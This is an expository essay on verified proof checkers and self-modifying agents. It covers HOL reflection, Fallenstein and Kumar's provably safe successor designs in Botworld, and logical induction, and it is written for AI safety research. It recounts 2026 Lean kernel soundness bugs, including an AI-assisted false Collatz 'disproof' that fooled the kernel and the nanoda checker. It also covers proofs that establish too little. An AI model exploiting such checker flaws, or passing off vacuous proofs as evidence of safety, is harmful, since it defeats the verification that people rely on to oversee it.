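A careless rule for definitions can make a logic inconsistent. Harrison mentions that early versions of HOL allowed a definition to depend on a type variable that didn't appear in the new constant's own type. A user could then define *c* as "type α has exactly one element", which is true if α is a type with one element and false if α is the type of truth values, which has two. Since *c* is a single constant, it follows that true = false.

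In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended Harrison's proof to definitions and then to an implementation. Their main goal was *soundness*, which here means that whatever the rules derive is true in every model. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a logic from proving this about itself, because soundness in this sense doesn't require any model to exist. If there were no models, the soundness theorem would be true but worthless. Proving consistency as well requires a model, and for full HOL that takes an extra assumption.

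They connected the logic to a program in three steps:

1. They proved the rules of HOL sound.
2. They wrote each kernel function inside HOL, closely following HOL Light's own code, and proved that it produces only theorems that the rules allow.
3. A tool translated these functions into CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. For each function, the tool also produced a proof that the CakeML code gives the same results.

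One of the simplest kernel functions takes a statement *p* and returns the theorem "if *p*, then *p*". The code first checks that *p* is a statement and not, say, a number. The proof shows that, given a well-formed input, the function either returns a theorem that the rules allow or reports an error.

The two remaining steps were to prevent other code from forging theorems by bypassing the kernel and to compile the whole system to machine code with the verified compiler. Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that appeared in 2022, completed both. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues also describe earlier work in which Myreen and Davis proved in HOL4 that the machine code of Milawa, a prover with a weaker logic, prints only true theorems. The proof needed no extra assumption because HOL is strong enough to contain a model of Milawa's logic.

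The proof about the CakeML kernel was carried out in HOL4, which nobody has verified in the same way. The kernel's developers say that other programs can check the exported proof. They also suggest replaying the proof in the verified kernel, which would come closer to true self-verification than any prover had at the time. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, because a broken kernel might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness.

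### From "provable" to "true"

The parent system in the last section needed a rule for inferring "this action is safe" from "this action is provably safe". Fallenstein and Kumar built software that proves such rules in HOL4. They call the logic they work in *outer HOL* and the formal copy inside it *inner HOL*.

Soundness alone isn't enough, because it guarantees only that a provable statement is true in every model of inner HOL. In some models, the word "safe" might mean something else entirely. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore construct a model in which the words of inner HOL have their ordinary meanings:

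1. They give each object of outer HOL its own set in the model, as a copy. The numbers 2 and 3 get different copies, and so do any two objects of different types.
2. Their software takes an expression, such as *x* + 1, and works from its smallest parts upwards. If the inner symbols for *x* and "+ 1" stand for the right copies, it proves that the whole inner expression stands for the copy of *x* + 1.
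3. The software replays the user's definitions in inner HOL, one by one, and adjusts the model so that each new word stands for the copy of what it means outside.
4. For a complete statement φ, this gives a theorem that the inner version of φ is true in the model exactly when φ is true.
5. If inner HOL proves φ, then by soundness the inner version of φ is true in this model. Therefore φ is true.

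The second and third steps were harder than they sound because a HOL definition can be *polymorphic*, meaning it covers many types at once. For example, one definition of "list" covers lists of numbers, lists of truth values and lists of lists. The software has to find each version that the statement uses and keep their copies separate. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of the work, names polymorphism as the source of the most important difficulties that earlier theory hadn't revealed. The software took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proof.

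The model also needs a universe of sets large enough to hold all the copies. Fallenstein and Kumar get one by assuming that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than the type of individuals. A size is strongly inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

- It is larger than the set of whole numbers.
- If a set is smaller than this size, so is the collection of all its subsets.
- Combining fewer than this many sets, each smaller than this size, never produces a set of this size.

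The set of whole numbers meets the last two conditions, since a finite set has finitely many subsets, and finitely many finite sets combine into a finite set. Similarly, an inaccessible cardinal can't be reached from smaller infinite sets by these operations. The assumption that such a cardinal exists is stronger than HOL needs, but it is standard, so people can judge it more easily than a list of custom axioms.

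Like any reflection principle that covers 0 = 1, the rule implies that the inner logic is consistent.

### Why the assumption can't be reused inside

The rule assumes in the outer logic that an inaccessible cardinal exists, but a proof in inner HOL may use only HOL's ordinary axioms. A successor limited to such proofs therefore can't apply the same rule to its own successor.

We can't simply move the assumption into the statement by having inner HOL prove "if the universe is inaccessible, then the update is safe", because the model can't contain a copy of the universe that contains the model. When Fallenstein and Kumar's software processes this statement, it produces the impossible requirement that the universe be smaller than itself. Referring to a second, smaller universe avoids this, but then the outer proof has to assume two inaccessible cardinals, which is the ladder of assumptions from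 the last section.

Fallenstein and Kumar ease the problem by leaving the number of cardinals unspecified, as model polymorphism does with κ. Suppose an operating system accepts an update only with a proof of this statement:

> For every number *t*, if there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals, then this update, and any later ones it permits, will behave safely for *t* further updates.

To show that the original system is safe for three updates, we assume three nested cardinals. The first update then has to be safe for only two more. The rule for passing from "provable" to "true" uses up one cardinal, leaving the two that the update's own proof requires. Because every proof covers all values of *t*, the statement can stay the same from one update to the next, and the update can use the same argument for its successors.

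To conclude that the original system is safe for any number of updates, people outside it have to assume that nested cardinals exist for every *t*. They do if there is a *Mahlo cardinal*, a still larger kind of infinity. The existence of a Mahlo cardinal is a strong assumption, but set theorists often use it.

Milawa lets a user replace the entire proof checker, given a proof that the old checker could also have proved everything the new one can. The new checker may be much faster, but it can't prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a version of HOL that would instead require a proof that whatever the new checker accepts is true. This would allow real extensions of the logic, but would need stronger assumptions.

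### The attempt to build an agent in Botworld

Kumar and Fallenstein next tried to use this work in a self-modifying agent. They chose Botworld, a simulated world whose robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The agent's program is part of this world, and each action includes choosing which program to run next. In standard models, by contrast, the agent is outside its environment, so nothing can alter its program.

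According to Kumar and Fallenstein's slides, they formalized the following parts:

- The rules of the world are a function from each state to the next, and the robots run programs written in CakeML.
- A "state with a hole" is a description of the world with the robot's next action left blank. Filling the blank with different actions shows what each would lead to, so the robot can compare them.
- A library automates the step that uses up one inaccessible cardinal.

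They also laid out the suggester-verifier design from the last section as a program. In this version, the suggester sees the fallback before making an offer, and the offer includes both an action and the program to run next. The robot adopts the offer if the accompanying theorem has the right form. Checking the form is enough as long as only a sound kernel can create theorems, which is one reason the verified kernel mattered to this project.

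They did not build the complete agent. The original proposal was for a robot that rewrites itself into a provably safe robot of the same design. The slides describe the "eventual project" as finding out how far theorem-proving technology was from making this possible. Kumar thought it could be done and estimated that it would take 4 person-years, on top of more than 25 that had already gone into the prerequisites. That estimate is from 2017, before AI systems could write long formal proofs, so the remaining work might now take much less effort. None of the later work on checkers described below builds the agent.

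A finished robot would show that the reasoning works in a real program with all its details. It would be weaker evidence about robots in the physical world, because the formalization matches Botworld's rules exactly, so the agent could never be wrong about its environment in the way that the car's designers could be wrong about the wind.

### Verified checkers for Rocq and Lean

Most new formal proofs are written in systems with more complicated logics than HOL, such as Rocq. The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, has used Rocq to verify a checker for a large part of Rocq's own logic. The proof assumes that every calculation in the logic eventually stops. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving this assumption in Rocq, because such a proof would imply that Rocq's logic is consistent.

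*Lean4Lean* (2024) describes a checker for Lean that Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. The checker was the first complete alternative to the official kernel, which is written in C++. It can check all of Mathlib but is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro has proved parts of the checker correct, and this work exposed a soundness bug that has been fixed.

The largest missing part is a formal proof that Lean's theorems are true in a model built from sets. Logicians have an informal argument for this, but according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), the abstract of a talk in January, nobody had formalized it. According to slides by Broekhoff (2025), the argument assumes that ordinary set theory stays consistent when one adds *n* inaccessible cardinals, for every *n*. Lean therefore depends on much the same hierarchy of infinities as Fallenstein and Kumar's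 operating system. A machine-checked proof in Lean would have to assume something that Lean can't prove, as Harrison's did.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

Lean's kernel had several soundness bugs. A release note of 22 July (Lean, 2026) credits Patrick Hulin and the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol with finding one that let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement. To exploit it, the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in simpler ways.

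The kernel bug described earlier, which Lean's developers fixed on 28 July, was more serious because it could also defeat *comparator*, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest. The bug was in how the kernel handled *nested inductive types*, such as trees in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. A postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains how the bug came to light. On 25 July someone published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with help from AI and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to settle for almost a century, says that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short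 proof of "False", and the developers had a fix within an hour of his report.

The disproof had also passed the independent checker nanoda by exploiting a different bug in that checker. Machine Logic's blog post about the episode, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. On 2 August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, described how to make Lean accept 0 = 1, also using nested inductive types. This may have been the same flaw.

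A complete soundness proof for the kernel's code would have exposed bugs like these, because nobody can complete such a proof for a kernel that accepts "False" (unless the proof's own assumptions are false). But it wouldn't have caught a bug that the security firm Trail of Bits revealed in September in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), because that bug was outside the kernel, in a basic function for extracting part of a string. The bug let a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem get Lean's blue check marks. Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

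### Using several checkers

Until someone verifies the whole kernel, people can compare the results of checkers written by different programmers. Comparator normally relies on Lean's kernel being correct. When the nanoda kernel is also switched on, at least one of the two needs to be correct, according to Lean's description of the tool. Comparator also relies on the user controlling the file that states the theorem, and on the untrusted proof being unable to escape its isolated environment.

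The Lean Kernel Arena, a public website that tests checkers on valid and invalid proofs, lists 36 entries written in languages from Rust to COBOL, though some are variants of the same program. In one set of results, 15 entries, including the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Lean4Lean accepted only 143 of the 150 valid ones, which is inconvenient but can't make a false theorem look true. These results are good evidence that the checkers no longer make known mistakes, but an invalid proof of a new kind could still pass.

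A second checker also helps less if it shares bugs with the first. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean probably shares some bugs with the official kernel, because Carneiro derived it directly from the C++ code. Nanoda is more independent, but it still accepted the Collatz "disproof".

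## Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements

A mathematician who saw the Collatz "disproof" of July 2026 could reasonably have doubted it before anyone found the kernel bug, because computers have tried enormous numbers of starting values and every value tried has reached 1. A proof assistant can't represent that kind of doubt, since it only checks whether a proof is valid. But a system that has to act before it can finish a calculation needs a way to judge statements it has neither proved nor refuted. Some researchers also hoped to use probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle.

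### Why ordinary probability theory doesn't help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output. If the output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you have to look at the coin to find out. If it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, you can find out by calculation alone. The second kind is called *logical uncertainty*.

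Suppose someone sells tickets that pay $1 if a certain distant digit of π is 7. Until you can compute the digit, a ticket is worth about 10 cents, because there are ten possible digits and nobody knows of a pattern that favours any of them.

Probability theory doesn't allow this answer, because it requires *B* to be at least as probable as *A* whenever *A* implies *B*. If the digit is 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic by a long calculation, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. You would then have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't 7, you would have to value the ticket at zero.

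An assignment of probabilities that obeys these laws is *coherent*. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) points out that a coherent assignment gives probability 1 to every provable statement, even if nobody has proved it yet. This includes the correct output of every computation that finishes.

One possible fix is to apply the law only after someone has proved that *A* implies *B*. This removes the absurd requirement, but it doesn't explain why 1/10 is a better answer than 9/10 before anyone has found a proof.

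The usual argument for coherence is that a bookmaker can offer an incoherent person a set of bets, called a *Dutch book*, on which that person loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for mathematical statements, because a bookmaker who has worked out whether a statement is true can always beat someone who hasn't, however sensible that person is.

### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

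A system that reasons about its own future also needs probabilities for statements about its own probabilities. These statements can produce paradoxes. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a partial solution by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They showed that a language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities if it allows a tiny error.

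Let *P* be a coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to every theorem of some theory, and let the language include a symbol for *P*. Ideally, for every statement φ and all fractions *a* and *b*, we would have

*a* < *P*(φ) < *b* if and only if *P*("*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*") = 1.

No assignment can satisfy this. Let *G* be the statement "*P*(*G*) < 1". By the rule above, *P*(*G*) is less than 1 exactly when *P* gives probability 1 to "*P*(*G*) < 1". But that statement is *G* itself, so *P*(*G*) would be less than 1 exactly when it equals 1.

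Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction, which is their *reflection principle*:

if *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*") = 1.

It implies a weaker form of the other direction, in which the intervals are closed, meaning that they include their endpoints:

if *P*("*a* ≤ *P*(φ) ≤ *b*") > 0, then *a* ≤ *P*(φ) ≤ *b*.

The difference between open and closed intervals avoids the paradox. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an announcement by one of the four, gives the example of a statement *G* that means "you give this statement a probability below 30%".

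1. If *P*(*G*) is above 0.3, the reasoner is certain that it is above 0.3. The reasoner is therefore certain that *G* is false, so *P*(*G*) = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. If *P*(*G*) is below 0.3, the reasoner is certain that it is below 0.3. The reasoner is therefore certain of *G*, so *P*(*G*) = 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So *P*(*G*) is exactly 0.3. The reasoner is certain that *P*(*G*) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and between any other two fractions on either side of 0.3. But no open interval that ends at 0.3 contains 0.3, so the principle doesn't make the reasoner certain about which side it is on.

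The reasoner can therefore give probability 0.3 to *P*(*G*) being very slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to it being at 0.3 or very slightly above. If the principle covered closed intervals, the reasoner would have to be certain that *P*(*G*) is at least 0.3, and the contradiction would return.

The proof that such an assignment exists takes any coherent assignment and lists every true statement of the form "the probability of this sentence lies in this open interval." It then considers all the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement on the list. At least one always exists, and any mixture of two of them is another. Given these facts and some technical conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment gives probability 1 to every statement on its own list. The theorem doesn't show how to find this assignment, and the announcement acknowledges that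 nobody knew how to compute one.

The result has other limitations. The assignment is coherent, so it gives the distant digit of π a probability of 0 or 1, which doesn't help anyone who can't compute the digit. According to *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a guide to the paper, the reasoner can't be certain that it satisfies the reflection principle. Roughly, if it were certain, it could repeat the three steps above, conclude that *P*(*G*) is exactly 0.3, and become certain that *G* is false.

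The tiny error is possible only in a *non-standard model* of arithmetic, which has extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. If *P*(*G*) is below 0.3 but above every fraction smaller than 0.3, the gap is positive but smaller than 1/*n* for every ordinary whole number *n*. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every assignment of this kind gives all its probability to non-standard models. A reasoner could therefore be certain that somebody eventually presses a button, and also certain, for each ordinary time, that nobody presses it then. This fits Fallenstein and Soares's finding that the system can procrastinate forever.

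### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen's team wanted probabilities that a program could calculate and improve over time. Their method, *logical induction*, treats probabilities as prices in a market:

- A slow *deductive process* publishes more theorems each day. For example, on day *n* it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.
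- The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement each day. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%.
- *Traders* are strategies for buying and selling shares at these prices. A trader has to be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to produce its orders for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³.

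The possible values of a trader's shares on a given day come from every assignment of truth values to statements that is consistent, by elementary logic, with the theorems published by then. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible profits grow without limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

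Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the deductive process publishes the theorem, and after that gains 50 cents a day at no risk. Its profits have no limit, so these prices fail the criterion. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will prove or disprove. If the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither statement alone, a trader who buys φ for 20 cents and ψ for 30 cents is certain to hold shares worth at least $1.

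This is a weaker requirement than avoiding every Dutch book. Someone who has computed the digit of π can still win a bet on it, but no efficient strategy can keep winning forever without risking more and more money.

One more rule is that a small change in prices can cause only a small change in a trader's orders. Without it, there might be no prices that prevent a trader from profiting. For example, a trader that bought the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents, and sold it otherwise, would profit at any price. If the trader's orders have to change gradually, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and so can't profit.

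This also makes it possible to construct the market. For any trader, an algorithm can find prices at which that trader would not trade. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and their colleagues combined the efficient traders into one "supertrader", which includes more of them each day, and set prices at which it would not trade. They proved that the resulting program meets the criterion for any deductive process.

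### Learning patterns before proofs arrive

Imagine a very slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. Running the program on a particular input would prove it for that input, but that might take centuries. Logical induction guarantees that the price on day *n* of the statement "on input *n*, the output is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the program takes to run.

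The proof uses a trader that waits until one of these prices is below 99 cents, buys a share, holds it until the deductive process proves the statement, and then starts again. It never risks more than $1, and it gains at least one cent per share. If the price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market. The same argument works for 99.9 cents, and for any list of theorems that an efficient program can write down. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

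The prices also come to reflect relationships between statements. For the slow program, the prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" approach a total of $1 while nobody can yet tell which is true.

Suppose the market prices a list of digits of π that are so far apart that it can't compute each one by the day it has to set the price. If 10% of them are 7s, and no method available to the traders can pick out a subset with a different frequency, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, until someone computes the digit and the price moves to $0 or $1. This result is conditional because nobody has proved that the digits of π are this hard to predict.

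### What follows about calibration

Suppose an efficient program can write down a list of statements, each of which the axioms can prove or refute. For a given range of prices, such as 79 to 81 cents, the *n*th statement counts if its price on day *n* is in that range. (Statements priced near the edge of the range count only partly.) If the total count grows without limit and the fraction of counted statements that are true converges, it converges to a value between 79% and 81%.

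If the fraction never converges, the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning to the range or arbitrarily close to it. Garrabrant et al. give an example. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and for each group, one unpredictable digit of π decides whether its statements are all true or all false. A price of 50 cents is sensible for every statement. But when a group ends, it makes up about 90% of all the statements so far, so the fraction of true statements is either at least 90% or at most 10%. The reasoner looks badly calibrated at those times, although its prices are as good as they could be.

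A stronger result holds when traders can learn whether each selected statement is true before the market prices the next one. The average difference between price and truth value then goes to zero, even if the frequency of true statements never converges.

These theorems assume that the axioms are consistent. They don't require independent draws from a distribution, because the axioms determine which statements are true. They also cover statements that behave like the hostile weather in the section on calibration. An example is a series of daily statements, each of the form "today's price of this statement is below 80 cents". Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 80 cents and sell if it were clearly above, so the price eventually gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on. The market doesn't need the coin tosses that the forecaster facing hostile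 weather needed, because neither the traders nor the calibration test can react sharply to a tiny change in price.

### Trust in one's own future beliefs

The market's prices also become accurate for statements about the prices themselves. If today's price of φ is clearly between *a* and *b*, the price of "today's price of φ is between *a* and *b*" approaches $1 along a sequence of such statements. This resembles the reflection principle of 2013, but here a program can calculate the probabilities.

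Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen's team also proved that today's price approaches the price that the market expects to set on a given later day, so it never keeps expecting to revise its beliefs in a particular direction. Their self-trust theorem is roughly that, for any probability *p*,

probability now of φ, given that the later probability of φ is above *p*, is at least *p*,

with an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass.

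The word "roughly" is needed because the exact version would be unreasonable. Let φ be "the later price of φ will be below 50 cents". Someone who learned that the later price would be above 50 cents should conclude that φ is false, not that it is at least 50% likely. The theorem gives little weight to later prices that are only barely above *p*, and the price of this φ ends up only barely above 50 cents.

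The market's prices also come to support the consistency of its axioms, within limits. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the price of "there is no proof of a contradiction with at most *f*(*n*) symbols" approaches $1 as *n* grows. But the price of "there is no proof of a contradiction of any length" does not converge to $1, because a statement's price does so only if the axioms prove it, and by Gödel's theorem they can't prove this one.

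### Guarantees with no deadline

All these results describe what happens eventually, and none gives a useful bound on how long that takes. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen's team prove that a market that meets the criterion still meets it if you change its prices in any way on finitely many days. The market could therefore set nonsensical prices for the first million days, and the criterion would not protect a system that relied on them to approve an action on day 1,000. Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, gives a definite margin of error for 10,000 examples, although it depends on an assumption about the data.

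The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen's team call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It doesn't prioritize particular questions, so a system that urgently needed to determine whether an action was safe couldn't direct the market's computation to that question.

### Why this doesn't make a successor safe

Suppose a parent system considers a successor that takes an action whenever it assigns a probability of at least 99.9% to "this action is safe". The self-trust theorem seems to give the parent a reason to agree with the successor's judgements without knowing them in advance. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust for a parent that relies only on proofs.

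This guarantee is much weaker than a proof that the successor is safe. The theorem concerns the same market's later prices, so it doesn't cover a successor with a new design. Its error shrinks only in the long run, while the parent has to decide on a particular day. Even with zero error, the 0.1% risk from each action would add up over many actions.

Requiring certainty brings the old problem back, because the parent would need the rule that whatever has probability 1 is true. According to *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), this rule contradicts another natural one, that whatever you can prove has probability 1. Let *G* be the statement "the probability of *G* is not 1". If *G* had probability 1, it would be true by the first rule, so its probability would not be 1. Its probability is therefore not 1, which proves *G*. But by the second rule, *G* then has probability 1,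 which is a contradiction.

Engineers could in principle prove that a program meets the logical induction criterion, since a proof already exists on paper. They would then know that its probabilities eventually become reasonable, but not that any particular successor is safe.

Kumar and Fallenstein ended their 2017 slides by asking for designs that improve on suggester-verifier "to support logical induction and non-proof-based reasoning". The suggester can already use probabilities, but the verifier accepts only proofs. Suppose the system can pay 50 cents for a ticket that wins $1 unless a distant digit of π is 7, and its fallback is not to bet. The ticket is worth about 90 cents to anyone who can't compute the digit. But if the system's definition of expected utility depends on the actual digit, the suggester can't prove that buying the ticket is at least as good as not betting, so the system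 has to refuse it.

The slides don't describe a design that would accept the bet. Anyone building one would have to decide how high a probability is enough and how to tell whether the prices have become reliable. They could require proofs for a few strict limits, such as never overwriting a certain file, and use probabilities to choose among the actions that respect those limits. The system could then buy the ticket. But before replacing itself, it would still have to prove that its successor respects the same limits, which would require one of the earlier solutions, such as model polymorphism or a verifier that never changes.

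## When AI systems write the proofs

Suggester-verifier and similar designs work only if something can write the proofs. For decades, only specialists could write them for large programs, and they needed years. AI systems can now do much of the work in weeks, so the harder problem is making sure they prove the theorem people need.

### The falling price of a proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program allows. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CompCert4Lean* that CompCert's first verified version took about three person-years, spread over five years, for 42,000 lines of Rocq. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, seL4 took twenty years. This probably means person-years, because Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, had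 proved its C code correct by 2009.

Recent projects took far less time. Three people spent five months verifying Curve25519-dalek, a widely used cryptographic library. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system wrote a new proof in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in fees. The system started with a contract for each public function, stating what the function must do, and a trusted library of axioms and arithmetic facts. The fees therefore exclude a good deal of work that people had to do first. Two of the researchers also work for &Truth. Cade Metz of *The New York Times* reports that it is one of several startups hoping to verify the world's software with AI.

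According to slides from Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, Ilya Sergey verified part of the Move programming language in 27 working days with help from Claude. The estimate without AI was five to six months. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies.

Wang, Chen and their co-authors moved the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. One expert directed many AI agents at once, and only three of 1,071 human interactions with them involved technical direction. The agents could read the original proofs, which made the task easier than verifying a compiler for the first time. But Rocq's tactics don't work in Lean, so the agents couldn't just copy the proofs and had to rebuild them for 4,908 statements.

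### What Google DeepMind proved about Signal

The largest of these projects concerns the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In November 2026 Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, described proofs about libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. The proofs cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps changing the keys afterwards. They establish four properties:

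- *Handshake secrecy*: outsiders can't learn the secret that two people agree on at the start.
- *Authentication*: each person is communicating with the person they think they are.
- *Forward secrecy*: someone who steals the current keys can't use them to read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: once the thief loses access, later messages become secret again.

Most earlier proofs about such protocols concerned a mathematical description of the design. These ones go down to the machine code for AArch64, a common type of processor, so nobody has to trust the compiler. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) and Tom's Hardware, the work took four weeks and went roughly as follows:

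1. Agents wrote a formal model of the processor's instructions, its registers and memory, and Linux processes.
2. People and AI models together turned Signal's security goals into specifications in Lean, and human experts reviewed every one.
3. Other agents wrote the proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.
4. Agents audited the result and flagged 1% of it for people to look at again.

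The agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean about the protocol's mathematics and 5.3 million to show that the machine code implements it. (The summary of Google DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives a lower figure, "over three million".) The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which people have to get right because no proof checks them. There are about 250 lines of proof for each of those lines, and nobody needs to read the proof. Reviewing even the flagged 1% would mean reading about 65,000 lines, more than the whole first version of CompCert.

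The proofs also use contracts and assumptions in place of the low-level cryptographic components, according to Libnanews' *Signal*, so they show that the protocol code is secure if those components do what their contracts state. The handshake is meant to keep messages secret from future quantum computers, but its authentication still depends on an assumption of classical cryptography. The proofs cover a library, not a whole app, so they probably wouldn't reveal extra code in an app that copied people's messages, as Tom's Hardware points out.

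Four weeks also understates the total effort. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the project and that Google hasn't disclosed what the project cost. Chaudhuri himself thinks there is "a long distance to go" before the method works for all software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

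### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that Lean FRO ran the code through Lean's checker and said the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

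This is strong evidence, but a day is a short time. It took three days for anyone to trace July's Collatz "disproof" to a kernel bug. Other people can run the same 17 million lines through kernels written in other languages.

The length of the proof matters less than it seems to, because the theorem is short. It states that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A mathematician can read that statement and the definitions behind it, and let the kernel check the rest. For Signal, people have to read 26,000 lines, many of which describe a processor.

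### Scores on benchmarks

The best reported scores on tests of program verification are now very high. Verina is a set of programming tasks in Lean, each with a specification and a theorem to prove. When it was introduced in 2025, the best model tested proved fewer than 5% of the theorems at the first attempt. In *Aleph Prover*, Logical Intelligence now claims a score of 100% for its own system, Aleph, and 96.8% for a competitor, Aristotle. On another set of 100 tasks from real software, it claims 94% for Aleph, 69% for Aristotle and 65% for Gemini 3 Pro. The company is reporting on its own product, so these figures need independent confirmation.

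Success rates are lower on harder problems. *ProofCoder* (Afonso, Lynce and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 280 statements about C programs, including parts of the Linux kernel. The agent proved 60%, while the best earlier system proved 47% at about twice the cost. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because 200 of the statements have no reference proof and some of them may be false.

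In one case, the agent had to prove that a property of the items before position *i* in an array also held for an item at or before *i*. The earlier system correctly split this into "before *i*" and "at *i*", but did not recognize that the second case was already among its assumptions under another name. It kept trying other approaches until it ran out of budget. ProofCoder looked up the definition and finished the proof in two more steps.

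Both tests of real software measure how well a system proves statements that somebody else wrote. A high score doesn't show that the system can work out what to prove, which is now most of the job. Chaudhuri and colleagues spent most of their effort on specifications, and Tom's Hardware quotes their main lesson: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove".

### How a correct proof can establish too little

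A theorem may have preconditions that nothing satisfies. Suppose an AI system proves this about an encryption program:

> For every message *m* and key *k*, if *k* is 256 bits long and *k* is shorter than 200 bits, then decrypting the encrypted message gives back *m*.

No key meets both conditions, so the theorem is true of every program, including one that deletes the message. The contradiction is obvious here but easy to miss when the two conditions are in different files. One remedy is to require a second proof that at least one realistic input satisfies all the preconditions.

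CompCert's theorem has a milder form of the problem. It states that *if* the compiler succeeds, the assembly code behaves as the source program allows, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. The theorem also allows the assembly code to do anything once the source program does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Ordinary tests can show that the compiler doesn't just reject programs. The Lean version correctly compiles all 139 applicable small test programs, with and without optimisation.

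A definition can also fail to match what it is meant to describe. *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026) reports that a review caught this mistake in an AI model's definition of a protocol in which two people, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key. The definition computed the key from Alice's string and Bob's string, although neither of them had both. Lean could have checked theorems about that key even though nobody following the protocol could have computed it.

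The model of the hardware may be wrong. On AArch64 processors, writing to the lower half of a 64-bit register sets the upper half to zero. If a formal model left the upper half unchanged, someone could prove the correctness of a program that stores part of a number there, but the real chip would erase that part. According to *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as advertised and that the code managing the processor's caches is correct. The proofs also leave out about 1,200 lines of startup code.

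These failures occur in software that people already use. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* describes a review of two verified cryptographic libraries whose functions are used in Google projects and in Signal. The reviewer, Kobeissi, found 13 problems that verification had not caught. Nine were in unverified code, and four were in the specifications and proofs.

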